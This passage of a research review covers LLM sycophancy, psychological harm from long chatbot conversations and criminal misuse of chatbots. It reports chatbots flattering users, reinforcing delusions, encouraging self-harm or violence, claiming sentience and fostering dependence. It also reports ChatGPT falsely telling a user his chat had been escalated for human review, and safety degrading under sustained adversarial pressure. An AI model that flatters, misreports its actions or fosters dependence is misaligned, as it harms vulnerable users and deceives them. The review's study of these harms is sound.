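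Little in the preference data looks sycophantic. The preferred answers agreed with users about as often as the rejected ones, and when only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false premise, it was the preferred one 11% of the time. The trained model seems to have learned a difference between the two writers that is slight in each pair but spread across many thousands of them. Preference training can therefore increase sycophancy even if nobody involved prefers agreement.

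#### Two kinds of agreement

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that researchers disagree partly because they use "sycophancy" for two behaviours. A model may defer to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", or it may capitulate, giving up an answer it has already stated. The team tested 13 versions of models from five families, at various stages of training.

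All the pretrained models deferred to some extent, and a professor's claim swayed them more than a claim from a stranger known to be unreliable. Capitulation, or giving up an answer when the user objects, mostly appeared after further training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three pretrained models that could be tested usually kept their answers, while every later version gave up more answers than the pretrained model it was built from. Tülu 3 capitulated most after fine-tuning and less after preference training, while OLMo 2 capitulated more after each stage.

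The wording of an objection strongly affects whether a model changes its answer. Llama 3.1, the pretrained model behind Tülu 3, rarely changed its answer when the user simply objected, but it switched about half the time when the user named another answer. This fits its score of 59% in Yang and colleagues' test. Several fully trained models switched to the user's answer almost regardless of their earlier confidence, which suggests that they were complying with the user rather than weighing evidence.

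Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. Suppose a model's preferred answer leads the user's by 1 point in log-odds. A suggestion that shifts the log-odds by 2 points toward the user's answer makes the model switch. If later training raises the lead to 5 points, the model keeps its answer, although the suggestion still shifts the log-odds by 2. Training after pretraining made models much firmer in their preferred answers, so they could change fewer answers while giving the user's opinion just as much weight.

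That explanation does not settle every conflict. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, also inserted suggestions and other misleading cues into questions. In four of five model families, the pretrained model switched to the wrong answer at most four times for every 100 switches by its fully trained version. Yao and colleagues tested several of the same models but found more switching in pretrained models than in later ones. Part of the difference may arise because Gupta and colleagues compared total switches, and a pretrained model that gets fewer questions right has fewer correct answers to lose. The fifth family in their study was Qwen2.5, whose developers used earlier chat models to filter and write some of its pretraining text. That text may have made the pretrained model sycophantic, though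 Gupta and colleagues could not test this.

#### What human raters reward

The studies of open models do not directly test OpenAI's explanation. According to Blank and colleagues, an AI judge chose the preferred answers for Tülu 3 and for much of the OLMo 3 data, while ChatGPT's thumbs signal came from users. Yang and colleagues add that commercial models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. Those models had already been through preference training, so human preferences may have reached the open models indirectly.

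Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined human choices directly in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They distinguish agreement from *inappropriate* agreement, which means endorsing a claim when the situation calls for correction or doubt. Agreement is appropriate when, for example, a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

In three collections of human ratings, people tended to prefer the more agreeable answer, though the preferred and rejected answers were often equally agreeable. In the collection with the strongest tendency, the preferred answer was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In the weakest, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference for agreement occurred where the user was right. But when users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, made unsound moral claims or misjudged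 a personal dispute, the preferred answer was more agreeable 23 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback does not broadly teach models to flatter. But they did not train a model on these ratings, and under the exponential formula even a weak preference is enough to teach flattery. When ties are excluded, raters in the first collection chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, close to the 62% in the Sydney example. The finding therefore narrows the possible sources of sycophancy but does not show that its effects are small.

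The team also found that AI judges can push models toward agreement. They took 20 values that seemed likely to reward agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write a scoring guide for each. The guide for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong. A small model trained with these guides agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the guides favoured the opposite values. Guides for randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others, so developers can make this mistake but don't necessarily do so.

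The cause of sycophancy appears to vary with how a model is trained. Fine-tuning caused most of it in some open models, while the choice of writers for the preference data caused most of it in OLMo 3's responses to mild objections. User approval remains a plausible cause in the GPT-4o case, but the public evidence is not enough to determine how much it contributes to sycophancy in commercial models in general.

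### Why users like it

Users may not want the developer to correct a sycophantic model, whatever first made it sycophantic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with people who had answered the same requests for advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. On average, the models affirmed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than the people did.

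The clearest test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder reports one example in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

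These rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which a typical model gave to fewer than a third of the general advice questions. Forum members may also judge more harshly than most people, although the results held when Cheng and colleagues used other human judges.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. Those who talked to the supportive chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants in those disputes wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read a supportive reply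 apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

Participants nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot that gave them more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people enjoy having their good opinion of themselves confirmed. Many participants also mistook support for impartiality and described the sycophantic chatbot as "fair" or "objective". Supportive replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be why they made people less willing to apologise.

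The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Some participants in the third experiment may also have been right about their conflict. The team measured what people intended to do after a single conversation rather than what they did. Even so, the ratings show why a model that gives users worse advice can pass a short user trial. Relying on such a model for a long time may do more serious harm, including reinforcing delusions.

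### Remedies

Some simple remedies probably won't work. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreeable replies affected people's judgment just as much when the tone was neutral and machine-like, or when people were told that the reply came from an AI. Developers therefore have to change what the model says.

If biased rewards are the cause, the developer can correct them. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient change is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the Sydney example, the penalty is 0.5, equal to the advantage that the raters gave to agreement, and the model's rate of agreement stays at 20% however strong the optimisation. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model this way, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program chose among several answers.

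The penalty requires a program that can recognise agreement, which people often express through tone or by leaving things out. The developer must also know which beliefs are false. If the program makes mistakes, training may teach the model to exploit them. The penalty also only prevents agreement from increasing. Tülu 3 already scored 74.5% on personal advice before preference training, so holding it at that level would achieve little.

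For a model like that, Yang and colleagues recommend choosing and editing the data from pretraining onwards. The highest-scoring datasets tended to contain subjective, cheerful text with words like "glad" and "pleased", often about named people, so developers could start with text of that kind. Yang and colleagues did not retrain a model without these datasets, so the benefit of removing them is uncertain. They also argue that blaming users' preferences draws attention away from developers' decisions. But developers also decide how much weight to give those preferences, and OpenAI accepted responsibility for interpreting them correctly.

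Removing suspicious examples fails if the cause of sycophancy is spread across the data. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of OLMo 3's roughly 260,000 preference pairs, choosing those that most resembled the unwanted change, but sycophancy barely fell. They advise developers to take preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic. One way to do this is to have an AI judge choose from the answers of many models, as Tülu 3's developers did.

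Developers can also correct a trained model as it runs by steering its internal activity, as researchers have done to reduce toxicity. When Gupta and colleagues steered models away from following misleading cues, they recovered 7% to 20% of the answers that the cues had made wrong. They set the steering strength to preserve at least 90% of the answers that had stayed correct despite the cues. If a model already resists most misleading cues, the method could therefore break as many answers as it repairs.

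A developer can also make a model too firm, because users are sometimes right. Yao and colleagues note that making a model firmer also makes its wrong answers harder to correct. They would like a model to keep a well-founded answer when someone merely objects, give more weight to credible sources, and yield more readily when it was unsure. None of the models they tested did all three. A test that only counts how often a model changes its answer would favor models that reject valid corrections.

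Deployers also contribute to this, because many products now store information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the person asking directly before the question and tested 14 models. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The profiles and questions were artificial, so the increase in real products may differ. The team suggests leaving the profile out when a question calls for factual correction, which a deployer can do without retraining the model.

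All of these remedies may make a product less popular in the short term. Cheng and colleagues doubt that companies will accept that voluntarily, and want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before a model is released. The GPT-4o case partly supports them, since OpenAI released the update because users liked it. But OpenAI also withdrew it within days, without a regulator's order, once it was clear that users had been approving sycophantic answers.

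## Psychological harm in long conversations

Sycophancy can do more damage when a conversation lasts for weeks. Users, families and psychiatrists have reported three main harms. A chatbot may reinforce a delusion, a belief that conflicting evidence does not change. It may encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. A user may also come to depend on the chatbot and withdraw from other people. Journalists often call chatbot-related delusions "AI psychosis", although psychosis usually also involves symptoms such as hallucinations and disordered thought.

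### The Allan Brooks conversation

In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, who runs a small business in Canada, that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on him. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that Brooks had no history of mental illness. The conversation took 300 hours and ran to more than a million words. If it lasted about a month, that is around ten hours a day.

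In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. He found that ChatGPT had told Brooks he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and urged him to report them to the National Security Agency. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and treated signals from his "future self" as evidence that he could not die.

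Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks stop believing his theory. Gemini had not been part of the earlier conversation, which may be why its assessment was more sober.

Brooks then told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened. ChatGPT answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and later that the conversation was "marked for human review". Both statements were false, because ChatGPT could not request a human review, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. When Brooks wrote to the company's support staff himself, they explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. He complained that this was a serious report of psychological harm, and received a generic message about hallucination.

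OpenAI already had tools that could have detected the problem. In March 2025 it had published classifiers, developed with the MIT Media Lab, that identify emotional patterns in chats. Adler later ran some of them on parts of the Brooks transcript. In a sample of 200 messages, they labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was special, according to TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. OpenAI had not committed to using the classifiers in its products.

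These percentages would be more informative alongside the figures for ordinary chats. If the classifiers also label most cheerful homework sessions as unwavering agreement, an alarm based on them would be useless. But near-constant agreement over hundreds of messages is probably easier to distinguish from normal use than a single flattering reply is.

OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering GPT-4o update before May, but that was not enough to protect Brooks.

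### How ordinary replies add up

A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it has treated someone as a genius fifty times, its next reply will most likely do the same. Each encouraging reply also makes the user's next claim easier for them to believe and to share.

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how this process can differ between psychiatric conditions. The table summarises four of its examples.

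| Condition | What the user brings | How the chatbot replies | What happens over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | A belief that the neighbours are spying | Validates the belief | The user shares more elaborate theories and grows more certain |
| Mania | Exciting plans that leave no time for sleep | Shows enthusiasm | The user does more and sleeps less |
| Depression | Hopelessness and self-blame | Agrees, or calls withdrawal understandable | The user feels understood but withdraws further |
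| Obsessive–compulsive disorder | A fear of contamination | Reassures the user | Relief fades, and the user seeks reassurance again |

Most people would benefit from some of these replies, such as reassurance about an ordinary worry or enthusiasm for an ordinary plan. Developers train chatbots to be warm and validating partly for safety, so a filter that checks each reply on its own may find nothing to block.

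### Published cases and chat logs

Many of the known cases come from the press. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues collected 17 cases from news articles published between April and June 2025. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) summarises their three themes: some people believed they had a spiritual mission or had uncovered a hidden truth, some believed they were talking to a conscious or godlike being, and some mistook the chatbot's replies for genuine love. Several had started with practical tasks and gradually developed an all-consuming fixation.

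Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024. By March he was telling it that it was his only friend, according to transcripts that his family gave to Tuquero (2025). He later died by suicide, and his parents sued OpenAI. His messages show how much he had come to confide in the chatbot, but not whether he would have lived without it. The lawsuit presents only his parents' account.

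Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. Nolan reports that when Taylor wrote about violence, ChatGPT's first replies appeared to encourage him, but then its safety filters took effect and it urged him to seek help. Police shot and killed him that day after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. Unlike Brooks, Taylor was already seriously ill, so ChatGPT may have worsened his delusions without originally causing them.

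Medical records are less selective than press reports. Olsen and colleagues searched a large collection of psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* but note that it did not include the conversations.

Moore's team obtained the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm or whose families had. Many came from a support group, and journalists had already investigated some of their stories. The logs held 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so the team used a language model to label each one using 28 categories. Its labels matched the researchers' about as well as the researchers' labels matched each other.

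Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. Their definition is broad, since it includes replies that summarised the user's own thoughts, often adding that they were unique or had grand implications. These replies were the most common kind of sycophancy. Therapists also summarise what their clients say, but usually without making such claims about it.

All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person, and it misrepresented its sentience or abilities to all of them. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. When a message from either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on more than twice as long on average. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may both talk longer and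 bring up romance.

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 10%. In response to the 82 messages about violence towards others, they discouraged violence in 17% of cases and encouraged it in 33%.

These percentages come from 19 people who had been harmed, so they can't be applied to ordinary users. The researchers also left out logs with no sign of delusion and had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. But the logs do show that chatbots gave dangerous replies to real people in crisis.

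### Tests with simulated users

Researchers can test chatbots more systematically by having one language model play a vulnerable user and another score the replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues combined five conditions with six aims, such as seeking approval for something risky, to create 30 simulated users. Each held three conversations of up to ten exchanges with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810.

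Concerning replies became more common as the conversations went on, and increased fastest with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. The replies also depended on the user's aim. Users with obsessive–compulsive disorder generally received safer replies, but not when they sought emotional dependence or help with a risky plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk score and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, though Grok was an exception. There were also trade-offs between risks, so a developer who reduces one kind may increase another.

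*Nature Medicine* published the final version as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026). The University of Oxford says that clinicians who judged the same conversations substantially agreed with the automatic scores. It also warns that the simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often such replies occur in everyday use.

Brooks went through far more than ten exchanges. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (September 2026), Salmani and Lewis tested conversations with 51 replies. They gave three downloadable models two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing, and a separate classifier judged whether each reply was safe.

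| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

A test that stopped after one reply would have rated all three models as fairly safe. Their replies kept getting worse, even in later parts of the conversation where the classifier rated more of the user's messages as harmless. Salmani and Lewis think the models were building on their own earlier concessions, which remained in the conversation. This explanation is uncertain because the user may still have been pursuing the harmful goal indirectly in the milder messages.

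This experiment is only indirect evidence about people in distress. The simulated user was hostile and wanted forbidden information, whereas Brooks wanted to know whether his mathematics was right. Salmani and Lewis used only two requests and did not test the leading commercial chatbots. The experiment does support OpenAI's acknowledgement, reported by Nolan, that its safety features can degrade in longer chats.

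### A test of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that it switches on for users it knows or suspects to be aged 13 to 17. The non-profit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts just before the launch and again afterwards. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* rates the product an "unacceptable risk". Harrison Dupré (2026) reported the rating on 7 October in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*.

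Three child psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that warranted a referral to some kind of help. Testers sent them from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
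| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The share of replies about suicide and self-harm that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. For depression, the share fell from 63% to 3%, while for drugs it rose from 4% to 58%. ChatGPT also asked fewer questions, such as whether the teenager was safe at that moment. Nearly every reply contained a question before the launch, but only 13% did afterwards.

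ChatGPT generally refused to give methods of self-harm and consistently refused explicit romantic and sexual roleplay, and the clinical reviewers judged much of its advice sound. But it talked about itself as if it were a friend. When a tester mentioned that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

The alerts for parents worked poorly. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and described a crisis explicitly for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. Accounts that had discussed such subjects for weeks produced four alerts, two before the launch and two after it. OpenAI responded that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and added this to its help page. Common Sense Media stood by its interpretation because some of the test accounts had been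 linked for longer. But the delay could explain why the others produced no alerts, which makes the result less striking.

The comparison has other weaknesses. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new settings may not have caused the differences. The drop from 77% to 74% is about six replies and could easily be due to chance. Whether a reply names a hotline is also only an indirect measure of whether it keeps a teenager safe. ChatGPT offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder that didn't need them, and someone who keeps seeing unnecessary referrals may learn to ignore them.

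### Whether chatbots cause the harm

In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI published estimates of how many were in crisis. *We Build Around It* reports that about 0.07% of them, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. About 0.15%, or 1.2 million, showed signs of emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and a similar share showed possible suicidal thinking, according to Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, cautions that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

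These figures include everyone who showed signs of a crisis, whatever its cause. Many of them would be ill even if chatbots did not exist. Suppose one adult in 5,000 develops psychosis for the first time each year. Among 800 million users, that would be 160,000 people a year, or about 3,000 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some of them would have been using it heavily just before they fell ill, and a journalist could write a disturbing and accurate story about each.

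Vulnerable people may also seek chatbots out. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes much of the demand to loneliness and a shortage of affordable care. In the United States, 13% of people under 18 and 22% of adults have asked a chatbot for mental health advice, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*. Someone in the early stages of mania may sleep little and talk a great deal, and a chatbot is available all night. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite surveys that find worse mental health among heavier users, but this correlation doesn't show whether chatbot use made people ill or illness led them to use chatbots more.

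People had delusions about technology long before chatbots. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper about a patient who believed in an "influencing machine" connected to the bed by invisible wires. But no machine in 1919 could agree with the patient, whereas ChatGPT gave Brooks new ideas and instructions. Coincidence is therefore unlikely to explain everything in his case, though he might have become fixated on something else without ChatGPT.

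Some people benefit from chatbots. In a randomised trial that Moore and colleagues describe, American adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder used a generative AI therapy chatbot, and their symptoms improved significantly compared with those of people on a waiting list. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* that a review in *JMIR Mental Health* cites short-term reductions in loneliness as well as self-harm and addiction-like attachment. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot built for therapy can help, but it provides little evidence about the effects of spending weeks with a general-purpose one. Doing better than a waiting list is also fairly easy, since some people improve just from getting attention.

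The most defensible view at present is in the title of Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*. In the logs, chatbots reinforce delusions, and experiments by Cheng and colleagues on interpersonal disputes showed that agreeable replies can make people surer of themselves. We don't know whether chatbots often cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Even if they only worsen existing illness, that is a harm, and developers know that many ill people use their products.

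Better data could help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could assess people's mental health before they become heavy users and follow them for several years. If vulnerable people simply seek chatbots out, the difference in illness between heavy and light users should mostly disappear after accounting for their earlier health. Researchers could also check medical records and chat logs to see whether symptoms began before use increased. This is hard because psychosis often develops gradually, and the first symptoms may appear in the chat logs themselves.

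Companies could learn more from randomised trials, which they can already run by giving a new version to only some users. Suppose OpenAI gave five million randomly chosen users a less agreeable model and another five million the usual one. At a rate of 0.07%, about 3,500 people in each group would show signs of psychosis or mania in a week. If the usual model raised the number by 10%, its group would have about 350 more cases, roughly four times the difference that chance typically produces. Existing illness would be equally common in both groups, so it could not explain the gap.

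Such a trial could still mislead if researchers measured only what people type. A warm model may encourage users to reveal symptoms they already had, which would raise the number of symptoms recorded without making anyone ill. Researchers would need to follow outcomes outside the chat, such as hospital admissions, with users' consent. These outcomes are much rarer, so the trial would have to be larger or last longer.

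### What psychologists ask for

The AI Psychological Research Coalition held its first conference on 19 and 20 October 2026 at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. The conference's stated purpose was to set a common agenda for research and policy (AI Psychological Research Coalition, *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda*, 2026). *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that psychologists met lawyers, parents and campaigners there. The organisers had expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities.

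According to Fairplay, a children's advocacy group that supports it, the coalition wants to document the risks, inform the design of safer products and public policy, and help clinicians recognise and treat affected people. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) quotes Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, another campaigning organisation, declaring a "public health emergency" at the conference. Her claim goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has measured how much illness chatbots cause.

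Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the university who helped convene the meeting, presented a survey of more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one American state. More than half used chatbots, and two to four in each classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. The survey measured only a preference, and some of those children may have been lonely before they tried a chatbot.

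Moore and colleagues want general-purpose chatbots to stop expressing love or friendship and stop implying that they are sentient. They also ask companies to give independent researchers anonymised records of harmful conversations, including borderline ones, and to publish safety experiments whatever the result. Clinicians argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that tests should assess how a whole conversation develops rather than how it ends. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) describes how psychologists are pushing for safeguards to protect vulnerable users.

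### Which changes have measured effects

Changing the model has the clearest measured effect on what chatbots write. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues started conversations with 14 prompts about conspiracies, grandiose beliefs and pseudoscience, and continued each for 20 exchanges with a simulated user. Research assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In the ordinary chat window, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per exchange as GPT-5.

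GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely pushed back. Both models suggested outside help about equally often. GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, when a user in a spiral is likely to need it more. The two graders agreed only moderately about individual replies, but the main results held whichever grader the team used.

The team also tested the same models through OpenAI's service for programmers, which most researchers use because it is easier to automate. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour there as in the chat window, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 did somewhat worse in the chat window. Tests through the programmers' service can therefore give a badly wrong impression of what the public sees, making a model look either more or less harmful. When the researchers repeated a test through this service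 two months later, the behaviour had reversed, so results may not hold for long.

Correcting a chatbot early also seems to help. In the study of 810 conversations, replacing a single concerning reply near the start made the later exchanges safer. This fits the idea that a model builds on its own earlier replies, and it means a safeguard doesn't have to catch every concerning reply if it acts early enough.

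A safeguard that reads the whole conversation might catch signs that a user is treating the chatbot as a companion. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a second model that rereads the dialogue for these signs and sometimes detected them as early as the first message. The test used only 30 dialogues, all written by a language model, so it shows little about performance with real people. False alarms would be a serious problem at full scale. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so wrongly flagging one in a thousand would affect more than a million people. OpenAI's small team of human reviewers already cannot keep up with disturbing chats, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

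Crisis referrals are easy to count, but the count does not show whether anyone calls the hotline. Moore and colleagues doubt that hotline numbers are enough, because many of the people whose logs they studied went through repeated crises while talking to a chatbot. They suggest trying trained responders who join the chat directly.

Adler recommends nudging users to end long sessions and start new ones. A new chat removes the earlier exchanges from the model's input, unless the product's memory feature brings some of them back. OpenAI has introduced break reminders, but Common Sense Media saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. Testers who spread nearly 400 prompts over several chats in three hours saw none. Timing the reminders by total use would catch long sessions spread over several chats, but a trial would be needed to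 find out whether people who see a reminder stop.

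## Malicious use

In malicious use, a chatbot does what its user wants, and the victim is usually someone else, as when a fraudster has it write love letters. This differs from cases where the chatbot fails the person using it, such as by inventing a drug dose or reinforcing a delusion.

Developers can often reduce inadvertent harm by making a model better at its tasks. That doesn't help against malicious use, because a model that translates more fluently or writes better code is also more useful to a criminal. The developer has to make the model less useful to a few people while keeping it useful to everyone else, usually without knowing which users are malicious.

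In 2020, OpenAI's researchers found almost no successful misuse on the forums they read. A year later, Weidinger and colleagues predicted that language models would make disinformation cheaper and more effective, help fraudsters write personalised scams, and help people write code for cyberattacks. They left out risks that depended on abilities several years away. Developers have since documented all three kinds of misuse. It is less clear whether language models let people commit crimes they could not have committed before, or only make existing crimes cheaper.

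Lower costs alone can cause more crime. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who receive a scam message loses $2,000, so each message earns 20 cents on average. If a message costs 50 cents to write, translate and send, the scam loses money. If a language model cuts the cost to 5 cents, the scam becomes profitable, even though the messages are no more convincing.

### Fraud

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for young Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements, which they paid to show to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. The scammers then used workers and automated replies on the messaging app Telegram to press each man to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "tasks".

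The network also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports on how much more money each victim might pay. In a few cases, users openly described themselves as scam workers, for example by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

A second network targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It posed as law firms that could recover the money for a fee, and used ChatGPT to make a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. It most often asked ChatGPT for translations, sometimes into "American English".

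OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes scam networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT to write scripts, impersonate people and translate. Anthropic (2025) found that fraudsters used AI at every stage of their operations, including to analyse stolen data and create false identities.

The prediction about fraud was therefore largely right, but language models mostly reduce the cost of fraud rather than give criminals new abilities. Romance scams are much older than chatbots, and a criminal network can hire translators and copywriters. The models make a bigger difference to an individual worker who speaks no English and can now write like an American lawyer. OpenAI also thinks that how scammers reach people, such as through targeted advertisements, matters a great deal however much AI they use.

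Nobody knows how much money these networks took. The dating scammers' messages suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. ChatGPT could still cause more fraud than it prevents, because a scammer can send one generated message to thousands of people, while someone who checks a suspicious message usually protects only themselves.

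### Disinformation

Language models have clearly made disinformation cheaper to produce, but there is little evidence that they have made it more effective. In one case, accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments. Accounts on X and Telegram that seemed to belong to people in different parts of the world then posted them. Across the campaigns it studied, OpenAI found that some generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The popularity of the account that posted them probably explained more of the difference than the use of AI did.

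Some influence campaigns work hard to look respectable. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank, supposedly based in Israel, that published copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good. The campaign appears to have reached relatively small audiences.

Another Russian operation set up a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people, who apparently did not know who was behind it. Much of what the centre published was their own research rather than AI-generated text, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, such as creating fake leaked documents. Presumably they thought real researchers would be more convincing than generated articles.

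A model's refusal to help does not necessarily stop a campaign. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert operation against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit progress reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without its help. The reports described a much larger effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI matched some of the tactics to online activity. The refusal may have made the operation slower or less effective, but the reports do not show whether it did.

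Whether a comment is disinformation or ordinary opinion can also depend on who wrote it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably from China, that generated comments blaming data centres for higher household electricity bills. Many Americans could sincerely write the same comment. These comments were deceptive because the people behind them hid who they were, which a filter that reads only the comment can't detect. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the debate over data centres, which is a reason for outside researchers to check such findings.

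View counts are a poor measure of influence, since a reader may see a post and ignore it. Companies may also have failed to catch the most successful campaigns. So the prediction that disinformation would become more effective has been neither proven nor refuted.

### Cyberattacks

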